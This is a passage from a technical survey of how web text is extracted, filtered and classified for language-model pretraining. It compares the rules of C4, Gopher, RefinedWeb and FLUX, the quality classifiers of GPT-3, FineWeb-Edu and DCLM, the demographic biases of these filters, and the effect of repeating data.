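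Meta also wrote its own parser for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that human evaluators rated it favorably against popular parsers designed for article-like pages. The parser preserves the structure of code and mathematics. It also keeps the alternative text of images, because many sites show a formula as an image and write it out in that text. Meta removed all Markdown, the symbols that mark headings and lists in plain text, after finding that it worsened models trained mainly on web data. Ma and colleagues saw gains with text in Markdown, so the effect of Markdown may depend on the rest of the data.

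### What better extraction gains

To measure the effect of the parser alone, Ma and colleagues extracted text from the same two crawls with their own parser and with Trafilatura, then applied identical filters and deduplication to both versions. This left 372 billion tokens from their parser and 317 billion from Trafilatura. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 62 billion tokens from each version. The model trained on their parser's text averaged 50.82 percent on 13 benchmarks, and the one trained on Trafilatura's averaged 49.74 percent. Most of the difference came from questions about general knowledge.

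A gap of one point is not much larger than the noise. The better model's score dropped by 0.8 points between two neighboring checkpoints late in training, then recovered. But that model was ahead at 14 of the 15 checkpoints, by 0.7 points on average, so the advantage is probably real.

Ma and colleagues also note that their corpus beat FineWeb by 5.7 points in reading comprehension. Little of this lead comes from the parser, because the version extracted with Trafilatura beat FineWeb by 5.3 points.

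Both models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the test doesn't measure the benefit of keeping 17 percent more text. The extra text would matter more to a developer who was running out of data.

### The main rules and their thresholds

Developers usually filter by language first. RefinedWeb's pipeline uses a small classifier that recognizes 176 languages from short sequences of letters, and it drops a page if no language scores at least 0.65. C4's pipeline uses a different tool and keeps only pages with at least a 99 percent probability of being in English.

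Google researchers introduced C4 in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). Besides removing repeated passages, they applied these rules:

- **Lines:** keep a line only if it has at least three words and ends in a period, an exclamation mark, a question mark or a closing quotation mark. Delete any line with the word "Javascript", since many pages carry a warning to turn it on.
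- **Length:** drop pages with fewer than five sentences.
- **Placeholders and code:** drop pages that contain "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket, which is common in code but rare in prose.
- **Word list:** drop pages that contain any word from a public list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words.

DeepMind designed a different set for Gopher. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes rules that judge a whole page, which has to meet all of these conditions:

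- It has between 50 and 100,000 words, with an average length of 3 to 10 characters.
- It has at most one hash sign and one ellipsis for every ten words.
- At most 90 percent of its lines start with a bullet point, and at most 30 percent end with an ellipsis.
- At least 80 percent of its words contain a letter.
- It contains at least two of the words *the*, *be*, *to*, *of*, *and*, *that*, *have* and *with*. A list of product names would usually fail this test.

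The Gopher rules also limit repetition within a page:

| What the rule measures | Highest share allowed |
|---|---|
| Lines that are duplicates, or paragraphs that are | 30% |
| Characters in duplicate lines, or in duplicate paragraphs | 20% |
| Characters in the most frequent sequence of 2, 3 or 4 words | 20%, 18%, 16% |
| Characters in all repeated sequences of 5 words | 15% |
| The same for 6 to 10 words | 14% down to 10% |

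DeepMind considered ranking pages by the probability a language model assigned to them, but repetitive text is easy to predict and can rank high. To test the rules, the team trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 5 gigabytes of text from each stage of processing. The rules lowered the loss considerably, and deduplication lowered it further.

Meta borrowed from both sets for Llama 3. Its filter for repetition within a line came from Gopher's rules. Instead of dropping a page for a single bad word, Meta counted such words to find adult sites that its list of blocked domains had missed. Another rule compares how often each token *t* occurs on a page, p(t), with how often it occurs in the whole corpus, q(t):

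KL = Σ p(t) × ln(p(t)/q(t))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when a page is full of tokens that are rare elsewhere. A token that makes up 10 percent of a page but 0.001 percent of the corpus adds 0.10 × ln(10,000), or 0.92. A common word that makes up 6 percent of the page and 5 percent of the corpus adds only 0.01. Meta doesn't report its thresholds, but any threshold has to allow for length, because a short page contains few of the possible tokens and scores high even if it is ordinary.

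### One page under different rules

Suppose a clinic publishes a short page about a vaccine. The parser has removed the menu but left seven lines with 87 words:

| Line | Words | Result under C4's line rules |
|---|---|---|
| The HPV vaccine: what parents should know | 7 | deleted: no end punctuation |
| HPV is a common virus that spreads through sex. Most infections clear up on their own, but some lead to cancer years later. The vaccine works best when children have it before they are exposed to the virus. | 38 | kept |
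| • Two doses before the age of 15 | 7 | deleted: no end punctuation |
| • Three doses from the age of 15 | 7 | deleted: no end punctuation |
| Side effects are usually mild and go away within a few days. Call the clinic if you have any questions. | 20 | kept |
| Please enable Javascript to book online. | 6 | deleted: contains "Javascript" |
| 12 likes | 2 | deleted: too short, no end punctuation |

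Five sentences are left, exactly C4's minimum. But the page contains "sex", which is on the word list, so C4's rules drop the whole page. Even without that word, the page would have lost its title and the number of doses, which is probably what most parents wanted to know.

Gopher's rules keep the whole page, including the last two lines. The page has more than 50 words, six of the eight common words on Gopher's list and very little repetition, and only two of its seven lines start with a bullet point.

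RefinedWeb's developers added a rule for leftovers such as "12 likes". Their software deletes these lines, but if they make up more than 5 percent of a page's words, it drops the whole page. Here the deleted line is 2 percent of the words, so the software keeps the page. If it also deleted the Javascript line, the total would be 9 percent and it would drop the page. Short pages are at greater risk because a couple of stray lines can exceed the limit.

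### Whose text C4's word list removed

The list was first made to keep a search engine from suggesting offensive words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt C4 without the list to see which pages it had removed (*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, 2021). They grouped a sample of 100,000 of these pages by topic, and only 31 percent were in groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

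The list also removed some kinds of English much more often than others. The researchers estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data:

| Most likely dialect | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were also especially likely to be removed. Dodge and colleagues read 50 of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual.

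A model trained on tweets may misclassify the dialect of web pages, so the exact rates are uncertain. By the same model's estimate, African American English makes up 0.07 percent of C4's pages and would have made up about 0.11 percent without the list, so the list wasn't the main reason C4 has so little of it.

Dropping a page for a single word also removes long pages more often than short ones. The list removed 8 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the tokens, so the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the others. If one word in 10,000 is on a list, a 400-word page has a 4 percent chance of containing a listed word, and a 1,400-word page has a 13 percent chance.

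Later developers mostly avoided such lists. DeepMind instead chose Google's SafeSearch filter for Gopher, citing Dodge and colleagues. RefinedWeb's developers blocked adult sites by web address only, using a list of 4.6 million domains and a score for words in the address.

### How much text the rules remove

Mohri and colleagues measured retention rates on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool, the unfiltered Common Crawl text behind DCLM-Baseline. They did this for experiments on whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful. They applied each of the first three filters on its own:

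| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% |
| Gopher's repetition rules | 45.3% |
| Gopher's stop-word rule (*the*, *be*, *to* and so on) | 50.4% |
| All of RefinedWeb's rules | 13% |
| Full DCLM-Baseline process, with deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The filters overlap a lot. If they worked independently, the first three together would leave 28.2% × 45.3% × 50.4%, or 6.4%. RefinedWeb's rules include all three and several more, yet they leave twice that. One reason for the overlap is that a page in another language usually fails both the language filter and the test for English words.

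The English filter removes most of the discarded text. A little under half of the text that passes it also passes the remaining rules. Much of the discarded 87 percent would be usable in a multilingual corpus.

The last step, deduplication and the classifier, removes the largest share of its input, leaving only about a sixth of what the rules keep. It leaves even less at full scale, where DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens are 1.6 percent of its pool. The difference probably arises because a small random sample rarely contains two copies of the same page, so deduplication removes less from it.

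### Whether filtered web text can replace curated collections

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) argued in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* that strictly filtered and deduplicated web text could be as good on its own as web text combined with books, scientific papers and other hand-picked sources. Until 2023, most developers had believed that a good model needed those sources too. The team produced 5 trillion tokens of English this way without a quality classifier. They excluded Wikipedia and other well-known high-quality sites so that developers could combine RefinedWeb with them later.

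In the most controlled test, they trained models of the same design on several corpora and averaged the accuracy over six tasks, mostly common-sense and reading questions. The Pile is an open collection in which books, papers, code and other selected sources make up most of the text:

| Training text | 1B parameters, 27B tokens | 3B parameters, 60B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% |
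| C4 | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| RefinedWeb before filtering | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| RefinedWeb after the rules | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| RefinedWeb after rules and deduplication | 56.2% | 59.8% |

Models trained on RefinedWeb performed clearly better than those trained on The Pile but barely better than those trained on C4, which also consists only of web text. The filtering rules improved performance, though deduplication improved it more. In a larger test, models with 1 and 7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb matched GPT-3 models of similar size.

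The results support the claim only for general English tasks. The tests included no programming and little mathematics or specialist knowledge, where curated sources such as code and scientific papers should help most. GPT-3 is also an imperfect example of a curated mix, since 60 percent of its training text came from Common Crawl. The developers themselves later drew 16 percent of the 3.5 trillion training tokens for their largest model from curated sources, and the other 84 percent from the web (*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, 2023).

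Penedo and colleagues also applied RefinedWeb's rules to other corpora. The rules raised the average score by 0.5 points for C4 and 0.8 for The Pile, though the team first had to loosen them for The Pile to avoid deleting books and code. On one version of OSCAR, another web corpus, the rules removed 40 percent of the text and lowered the score by 0.4 points. Deduplication improved all four corpora the team tried. Rules that work on one source may therefore need new thresholds on another, and removing more text doesn't reliably produce a better model.

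### Rules that keep more text

*FLUX* tests whether developers can keep more text without lowering its quality. Its main idea is to delete bad lines where older pipelines would drop the whole page. The team trained models with 530 million parameters on 10.6 billion tokens from each version and averaged the scores on nine benchmarks:

| Rules | Tokens left after deduplication | Average score |
|---|---|---|
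| Web address and language only | 42.4B | 41.76 |
| Standard page-level rules, with C4's word list | 23.4B | 44.24 |
| The same with line cleaning and another page-level filter | 21.0B | 44.68 |
| Final FLUX rules | 27.2B | 45.45 |
| FineWeb's process | 24.5B | 44.31 |
| DCLM's process without its classifier | 24.8B | 44.40 |

The final version omits C4's word list and uses additional line rules to remove the same kinds of junk. It kept 16 percent more text than the standard page-level rules and scored 1.2 points higher. It still discards a whole page when the line rules remove more than 5 percent of it.

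At a slightly larger scale, the gain in quality nearly disappeared. With 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the FLUX model scored 48.5 percent and the FineWeb model 48.1 percent. Almost all of this difference came from CommonsenseQA, one of the nine benchmarks. The FLUX rules still kept more text from the same crawl, 192 billion tokens, while FineWeb's process kept 170 billion.

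The preprint also reports a lead over DCLM for a model with 3 billion parameters, but that comparison is weak evidence about the rules because it includes a classifier that selects text resembling practice questions from the same nine benchmarks.

The experiments cover only English text from two recent crawls, and the company was testing its own product. The evidence is enough to conclude that standard rules discard some usable text, since a different set of rules kept 13 percent more text at about the same quality. It is unknown whether that would hold for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

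## How classifiers select text and what they gain

Hand-written rules remove menus, keyword lists and other obvious junk, but much of the remaining text is of little use for training. Many developers therefore score each document with a quality classifier and drop those with low scores. A good classifier raises the benchmark scores of small models by several points, but one trained on the wrong examples can make a corpus worse. The gains are largest on exam-style questions, and there is little public evidence of how much the largest models benefit.

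### GPT-3's classifier and its random cutoff

Developers train a classifier on positive examples, which represent the text they want, and negative examples, which are usually random web pages. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues used WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books as positive examples and unfiltered Common Crawl pages as negative ones. They used logistic regression to turn each document's word counts into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the document is to belong to the positive examples.

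Curated text is easy to tell apart from raw web text. *Data-Juicer* (2023), which presents a data-processing toolkit, describes a reconstruction of this classifier that found 98 percent of the curated documents. Of the documents it labeled as curated, 97 percent were. A similar classifier for computer code found only 54 percent of its positive examples, perhaps because of how the developers had chosen them. High accuracy shows that curated text differs from raw web text, but the difference could be in topic or style as much as in quality.

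OpenAI didn't use a fixed threshold. For each document with score *s*, it drew a random number from a Pareto distribution with the parameter α = 9 and kept the document if the number was greater than 1 − *s*. With the function OpenAI used, a draw exceeds *x* with probability (1 + *x*)^−α. Replacing *x* with 1 − *s* gives the probability of keeping a document:

P(keep) = (2 − *s*)^−9

| Score | Probability of keeping the document |
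|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

Brown and colleagues wanted to keep mostly high-scoring documents, along with some unlike their positive examples, and they chose α to match the scores that WebText received. They report that the filter lowered the loss on several other kinds of text. Gao (2021) points out in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* that they published no detailed analysis. Gao says the filter discarded about 98.7 percent of the text. This matches the total reduction in GPT-3's Common Crawl text, so it may include text that OpenAI removed as duplicates.

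### From Wikipedia's references to a language model's judgment

An older method, described in *CCNet* (2019), needs no negative examples. It scores each page by its perplexity under a simple language model trained on Wikipedia, then splits the pages in each language into three equal parts, from most to least like Wikipedia.

For the first LLaMA, Meta trained a classifier to recognize web pages that Wikipedia's editors had cited as references. For Llama 3, Meta tried this approach again with fastText, a fast classifier that relies on words and short word sequences.

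According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta also wrote a description of the quality it wanted and used Llama 2's chat model to label whether each page in a sample met it. Running Llama 2 on every page would have taken too much computation, so Meta trained DistilRoberta, a much smaller model, on these labels and used it to score the whole collection. Separate DistilRoberta classifiers identified code and pages with mathematical deduction or scientific reasoning. A multilingual classifier based on Llama 2 ranked pages in other languages.

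With this method, developers can define quality in a prompt and no longer need an existing collection of good text. Outsiders can't check how strict Meta's filters were, because its description gives no thresholds or retention rates.

### FineWeb-Edu's educational score

Penedo and colleagues applied the same idea in public to build FineWeb-Edu. They asked Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter chat model to rate the educational value of 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 by adding up points for separate criteria. Their prompt focused on grade-school and middle-school knowledge because the model might otherwise have favored highly technical pages such as scientific abstracts.

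The team then trained a small model to imitate the ratings. The model turns each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and uses linear regression to convert the embedding into a score. The filter rounds the score to a whole number and keeps pages that score at least 3. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours, and the filter kept 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 percent.

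To measure the effect, the team trained one model on each corpus, both with 1.71 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens:

| Benchmark | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 33% | 37% |
| ARC (school science questions) | 46% | 57% |

The MMLU gain is larger than it looks because random guessing would score 25 percent. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6 percent after 38 billion tokens, matching the FineWeb model's final score with about a ninth of the training tokens.

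The filter also had drawbacks. Penedo and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 as a compromise between performance on knowledge questions and on benchmarks such as HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. When they measured perplexity, the FineWeb-Edu model did better on Wikipedia, scientific papers, and code, but the FineWeb model did better on general web pages, Reddit posts, and tweets in African American English. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages about education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share about business, entertainment, and travel.

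### DCLM's comparison of filters

*DataComp-LM* (DCLM) introduces a testbed for comparing filters fairly. Every participant starts from the same pool and trains a model of a fixed size with fixed settings, so differences in scores should come from the data. The main measure is the average score over 22 tasks, rescaled so that 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score.

In the first comparison, models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 28.8 billion tokens:

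| Filter | What it keeps | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb's rules only | everything that passes the rules | 27.5 |
| PageRank | pages that other pages are likely to link to | 26.1 |
| SemDedup | one of several documents with similar content | 27.1 |
| Classifier on embeddings | documents similar to positive examples | 27.2 |
| AskLLM | documents that a language model considers helpful | 28.6 |
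| Perplexity | text that a small language model predicts well | 29.0 |
| Top-k average logits | text whose words are among the small model's likeliest guesses | 29.2 |
| fastText | documents similar to positive examples | 30.2 |

The fastText classifier, one of the simplest methods DCLM compared, outperformed the others, including asking a language model about each document, but its success depended on its positive examples. DCLM used OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, together with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The negative examples were random documents that had passed RefinedWeb's rules. About 400,000 documents, half of them positive, were enough to train the classifier.

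The team then tried other positive examples and thresholds with models of 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens. The first row comes from a separate experiment at the same scale:

| Positive examples | Documents kept | Average score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier (RefinedWeb) | all | 36.9 | not given |
| OpenWebText2, a copy of GPT-3's WebText2 | top 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |
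| Wikipedia | top 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | top 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | top 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| The same | top 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| The same | top 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |

Two of the conventional choices did worse than using no classifier, and the approximation of GPT-3's positive examples did only slightly better. OpenHermes and the Reddit posts added about four points. The top 10 percent of documents became DCLM-Baseline, although the top 15 percent did equally well on a broader average of 53 tasks. People's ratings of documents were of little use in finding good training text.

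DCLM-Baseline also produced a better model than FineWeb-Edu. After 280 billion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM-Baseline averaged 48.9 and scored 50.8 percent on MMLU, compared with 41.9 and 37.3 percent for one trained on FineWeb-Edu. The two corpora also differ in text extraction, filtering rules and deduplication, so the gap can't be attributed to the classifiers alone.

MMLU scores at this scale should be read with caution. For what appears to be the same filter and token budget, *DataComp-LM* reports 29.2 percent in one experiment and 38.3 percent in another, so the training settings or the pool probably differed. In the study of duplicates described earlier, a model of this size trained on the same number of tokens from DCLM-Baseline scored 42.2 percent. The 22-task averages for these three models are much closer, at 41.0, 44.1 and 44.4.

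A classifier trained on questions and answers might raise benchmark scores by selecting pages that contain the benchmark questions. To test this, the DCLM team removed matches with MMLU and HellaSwag from the corpus and trained again. The MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7 percent and the HellaSwag score from 77.9 to 78.4, so leaked questions probably don't explain the gains. The classifier may still favor text written like the benchmarks, which this test can't detect.

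### Why the tests use small models

Training two large models to compare two filters would take far too much compute. A run on one H100 chip takes 26 hours at DCLM's smallest scale and 7,300 hours at its largest. The largest Llama 3.1 model needed around 26 million H100 hours at the speed Meta reports, about 400 trillion operations per second per chip. DCLM could run 416 experiments only because most of them were small.

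Small models predict which corpora will work better in somewhat larger ones. In a comparison of ten ways of building a corpus, results at 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.98 with results at 2.8 billion and 0.84 with results at 412 million. The 7-billion-parameter runs used about 6 times the compute of the 2.8-billion runs and nearly 300 times that of the 412-million runs. Llama 3.1's largest model used about 6,700 times the compute of the 7-billion-parameter runs, so these correlations are weak evidence about a model of that size.

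Larger models might also need different data. A small model may score near chance on a hard task whatever corpus it is trained on, which hides the value of text that would help a larger one. Penedo and colleagues tested only pretrained models on academic benchmarks, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The DCLM team checked that its gains remained after such training, but it trained no model above 7 billion parameters and had too little compute to properly measure how much results vary between runs.

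The DCLM setup also avoids a shortage that large developers face. At every scale, the pool has about 57 times as many tokens as the training run uses, so a filter that keeps 2 percent leaves enough for one pass. A developer training on 15 trillion tokens would need a pool of over 850 trillion to match that ratio, more than three times the size of DCLM-Pool. Such a developer has to either use a looser filter or repeat more data.

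### How Meta set the data mix for Llama 3

After filtering, developers decide how much of each kind of text to use. Llama 3's final mix was about 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent text in other languages. Out of 15.6 trillion tokens, that is roughly 3.9 trillion tokens of mathematics and reasoning and 2.7 trillion of code.

Meta used another classifier to sort web pages by the type of information they contain, then reduced the share of categories that are too common on the web, such as arts and entertainment. To choose the data mix, the team trained several small models on each candidate and used them to predict how a large model would perform on the same mix. It then trained a larger model on the most promising mix and tested it on important benchmarks.

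Adding curated sources doesn't always help. The DCLM team replaced a third of several web corpora with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and posts from question-and-answer sites, and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Web corpus | Web text only | With curated sources |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| RedPajama's web text | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 |

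Curated text improved the weaker corpora and slightly worsened the best one. The 22 tasks mostly test language understanding, so this result doesn't contradict Meta's heavy use of mathematics and code. DataComp-LM reports that its models were weaker at mathematics and programming. Its final 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, with separate collections added for both subjects. That model scored 63.7 percent on MMLU, close to the 66.2 percent measured in the same paper for Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

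### Annealing and its small effect on the largest model

Developers can also save some of their best text for the end of training. In this phase, called annealing, they lower the learning rate toward zero and give more weight to selected sources. Meta found that annealing on small amounts of good code and mathematics improved scores on key benchmarks.

Meta annealed models on the training sets of GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The training problems differ from the test problems but are of the same kind. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0 percent on GSM8K and 6.4 percent on MATH, but does not make clear whether these are percentage points. The gains were negligible for the 405-billion-parameter model.

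Meta suggests that the large model could already reason well enough without practice on similar problems. It may also have had little room to improve on GSM8K, since the finished model scored 96.8 percent. That explanation is less convincing for MATH, where it scored only 73.8 percent. Meta left the training sets of common benchmarks out of its actual annealing data so the benchmarks would still measure general ability.

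Meta's result matters for filtering because many of the gains from selected text were measured in small models on exam-style benchmarks. If a classifier helps mainly by selecting text that resembles benchmark questions, a much larger model might benefit less. Meta's test doesn't prove this, since annealing on a benchmark's training set is an extreme form of selection and happens only at the end of training.

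The same doubt applies to a method Meta used to judge new datasets. Meta took a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model and annealed it on 40 billion tokens, 30 percent from the new dataset and the rest from the usual mix. This takes much less compute than running scaling experiments for every small dataset, but it measures how much the dataset helps a small model.

### When stricter filtering makes a model worse

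A classifier's score only approximates quality, and Gao tested what happens when developers rely on it too heavily. He applied GPT-3's random cutoff to scores from a fastText classifier trained with OpenWebText2 as positive examples, and varied the cutoff's parameter α so that the filter discarded between 41 and 93 percent of Common Crawl documents. For each setting, he trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 gigabytes of filtered text.

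Average accuracy over 13 tasks rose at first and then fell as the filter became stricter. Every model had the same amount of text, so a shortage can't explain the fall. Gao attributes it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. Under a very strict filter, the remaining documents have the surface features that the classifier scores highly, but they may be no better in other respects.

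He supported this by checking what the filter removed. The share of text resembling books stayed about the same until the filter discarded roughly 60 percent of documents, then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts began to fall even earlier. A filter that selected for quality in general should have increased both shares.

In DCLM, the strictest of three thresholds gave the best average, which seems to contradict Gao's results. That threshold was also stricter than any of Gao's, since it kept a tenth of text that had already passed rules and deduplication. But when the positive examples came from OpenWebText2, DCLM's filter also did worse than no classifier. Poorly chosen positive examples therefore explain both results better than strictness alone. Gao expected the best threshold to vary with the classifier and the task.

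### Better benchmark scores without better prediction

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) show that it is misleading to describe a classifier, as developers often do, as a way to find more text like a small, good collection. They trained models with 350 million parameters on text selected with different positive examples and thresholds. Stricter filters generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the school science benchmark. But for most sets of positive examples, a very strict filter made the models worse at predicting those examples. In some cases, the loss on them was higher than with no filter.

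The reason lies in how a classifier ranks documents. If p(good) is how common a document is in the positive set and p(web) how common it is in the crawl, a perfect classifier gives it the score:

*s* = p(good) / (p(good) + p(web))

Suppose news reports make up 10 percent of both the positive set and the crawl, while worked science explanations make up 2 percent of the positive set and 0.01 percent of the crawl. News reports get a score of 0.5 and the explanations a score of 0.995. A strict threshold drops all the news, even though news is five times as common as the explanations in the positive set. A language model trained on the filtered text then learns to predict the explanations well and the news badly.

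Measurements by Nait Saada and colleagues fit this account. They divided one positive set into ten parts by score and found that stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the top part and sharply raised it on the bottom part. They also tried a method that samples web text to match the positive set as a whole. When the positive set was OpenOrca, a large collection of instructions and answers, this method gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, but worse benchmark results.

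They think a classifier works mainly by avoiding text typical of the crawl, which includes most of the junk. They recommend using it to remove bad text on a large scale instead of looking for a tiny "golden" subset. Their accuracy curves only partly support this, since accuracy mostly kept rising as the filter tightened.

They also claim that filtered text can be better than the high-quality examples used to select it. They selected the 20 percent of a web corpus closest to OpenOrca, then used that text as a new positive set to select the top 1 percent. A model trained on the 1 percent reached 53.8 percent accuracy, and one trained on the 20 percent reached 50.1 percent. Some of this gain could come from selecting 1 percent instead of 20.

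Finally, they propose a stricter test of quality. If one text is really cleaner than another, training on it should produce a model that predicts even the dirtier text better. This mostly held when they made text dirtier by shuffling the tokens in some documents, but it failed for text ranked by a classifier. The result is a good reason not to treat a classifier score as a general measure of quality, and to test filtered corpora on more than science and knowledge questions, although developers can reasonably reply that they don't need a model to predict spam.

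### Whose writing counts as good

Selecting for certain topics and styles also selects for certain writers. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's classifier, used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers, and compared each newspaper's average score with census and school data.

Larger schools and schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas got higher scores. With the other factors held constant, a school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 points lower on a 100-point scale than one in an entirely urban county. Doubling local home values added 1 point. Topic had a much stronger effect on individual articles. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points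 lower than those that didn't.

The scores didn't match other measures of quality either. News sites with good and bad records for accuracy received similar scores. The scores of essays from an English proficiency exam depended far more on the assigned question than on the grade. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning nonfiction, and lower even than fan fiction.

The demographic effects are modest, and together the factors explain only 14 percent of the variation between schools. Gururangan and colleagues also caution that student journalism may not represent other writing. But GPT-3's cutoff could turn a small difference in score into a larger difference in how much text was kept. By the formula above, an article scoring 0.37 is 46 percent more likely to be kept than one scoring 0.30.

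Gururangan and colleagues didn't test how the filter affects a model's behavior, and changing the positive examples would change which text it selects. Newer classifiers also favor some kinds of text over others, as shown by the weaker fit of models trained on FineWeb-Edu to Reddit posts and African American English. Gururangan and colleagues argue that no corpus suits every purpose, so developers should state what they selected for and examine what they removed. Benchmark scores can't replace these steps, because a benchmark of exam questions won't show that a model has become worse at understanding how some people write.

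### Current practice

Recent developers combine several scores, which makes the corpus less dependent on the quirks of one classifier. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) used six small classifiers together to sort web documents into five quality tiers. The developers dropped the two lowest tiers and sampled more heavily from the best of the rest. They also grouped documents by content into more than 100,000 clusters and reduced the largest ones, which should counteract the narrowing that Gao observed. They report that both steps helped in their tests.

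*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens. Its developers scored each web document for factual accuracy, coherence, information density, grammar, depth, safety and leftover page clutter, and kept only those with a combined rating of "high-quality". These explicit criteria make the developers' idea of quality easier to examine than if they had selected text for its resemblance to Wikipedia. It is less clear whether a small model can judge factual accuracy from the text alone.

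FastText remains popular because it takes little compute. For *MiniCPM4* (2025), a family of models for phones and other small devices, the developers chose positive examples on the assumption that text which improves a language model in training will also train a good classifier. Developers can also skip the scoring step by using existing labels. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) uses quality labels, based on IBM's GneissWeb classifiers, that Common Crawl provides for every page fetched in a crawl.

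Saving selected text for a late stage has also become more elaborate. For the short stage after the main pretraining, *Olmo 3* tried many candidate sources, including synthetic math problems, in small experiments and then tested promising combinations. Before choosing a mix, it also fine-tuned models trained on the candidate mixes to see whether improvements remained after fine-tuning, the step that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

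## When to filter less: repetition, compute and model size

A strict filter leaves better text but less of it, so a long training run has to go through the same text several times. The first few repeats are nearly as useful as new text, but later ones add less and can eventually make a model worse. Developers with more compute therefore have reason to filter less strictly. Experiments from May 2026 suggest that with enough compute it may be best not to filter at all, but the compute projected to reach that point is about 2,000 times the estimated compute of the largest training runs.

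DCLM-Pool, the raw Common Crawl text behind DCLM-Baseline, has 240 trillion tokens. Filtering it with RefinedWeb's rules would leave about 31 trillion, while DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion. Training on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, would take about one pass over the RefinedWeb-filtered text or 8.7 passes over DCLM-Baseline. To choose between them, a developer has to know how much a model gains from repeated tokens.

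### The value of a repeated token

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the effect of repeating training data. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on parts of C4, using up to 900 billion tokens. In one set of runs, models of the same size processed the same number of tokens but had different amounts of distinct text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens once. Scores on 19 language tasks also did not differ significantly up to about four epochs.

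The team then extended the Chinchilla formula by replacing the number of tokens seen with effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

- D′ is the effective data.
- U is the number of distinct tokens in the corpus.
- R is the number of repeats, which is the number of epochs minus one.
- R* is a constant, fitted to the experiments, that sets how slowly repeated text loses its value.

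The formula assumes that the value of a token declines exponentially, so that after R repeats it is worth e^(−R/R*) times as much as a fresh one. Adding up this value over all the repeats gives the second term. Muennighoff and colleagues found R* to be about 15, which means that each pass is worth about 6 percent less than the one before. The table shows what the formula gives for R* = 15:

| Epochs | Effective data, as a multiple of the corpus | Average value of a token seen |
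|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 98% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 8.7 | 7.0 | 81% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 66% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 37% |
| unlimited | 16 | – |

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes the results as showing that repeating data causes negligible losses up to about four epochs, brings meaningful gains up to about 16, and brings no further gains after 40.

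For the developer with DCLM-Baseline, training on 33 trillion tokens, repeats included, would be equivalent to training on 7.0 × 3.8 trillion, or about 27 trillion, fresh tokens. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, this difference raises the model's loss by only about 0.002, so a filter that improves the text even slightly would make up for it.

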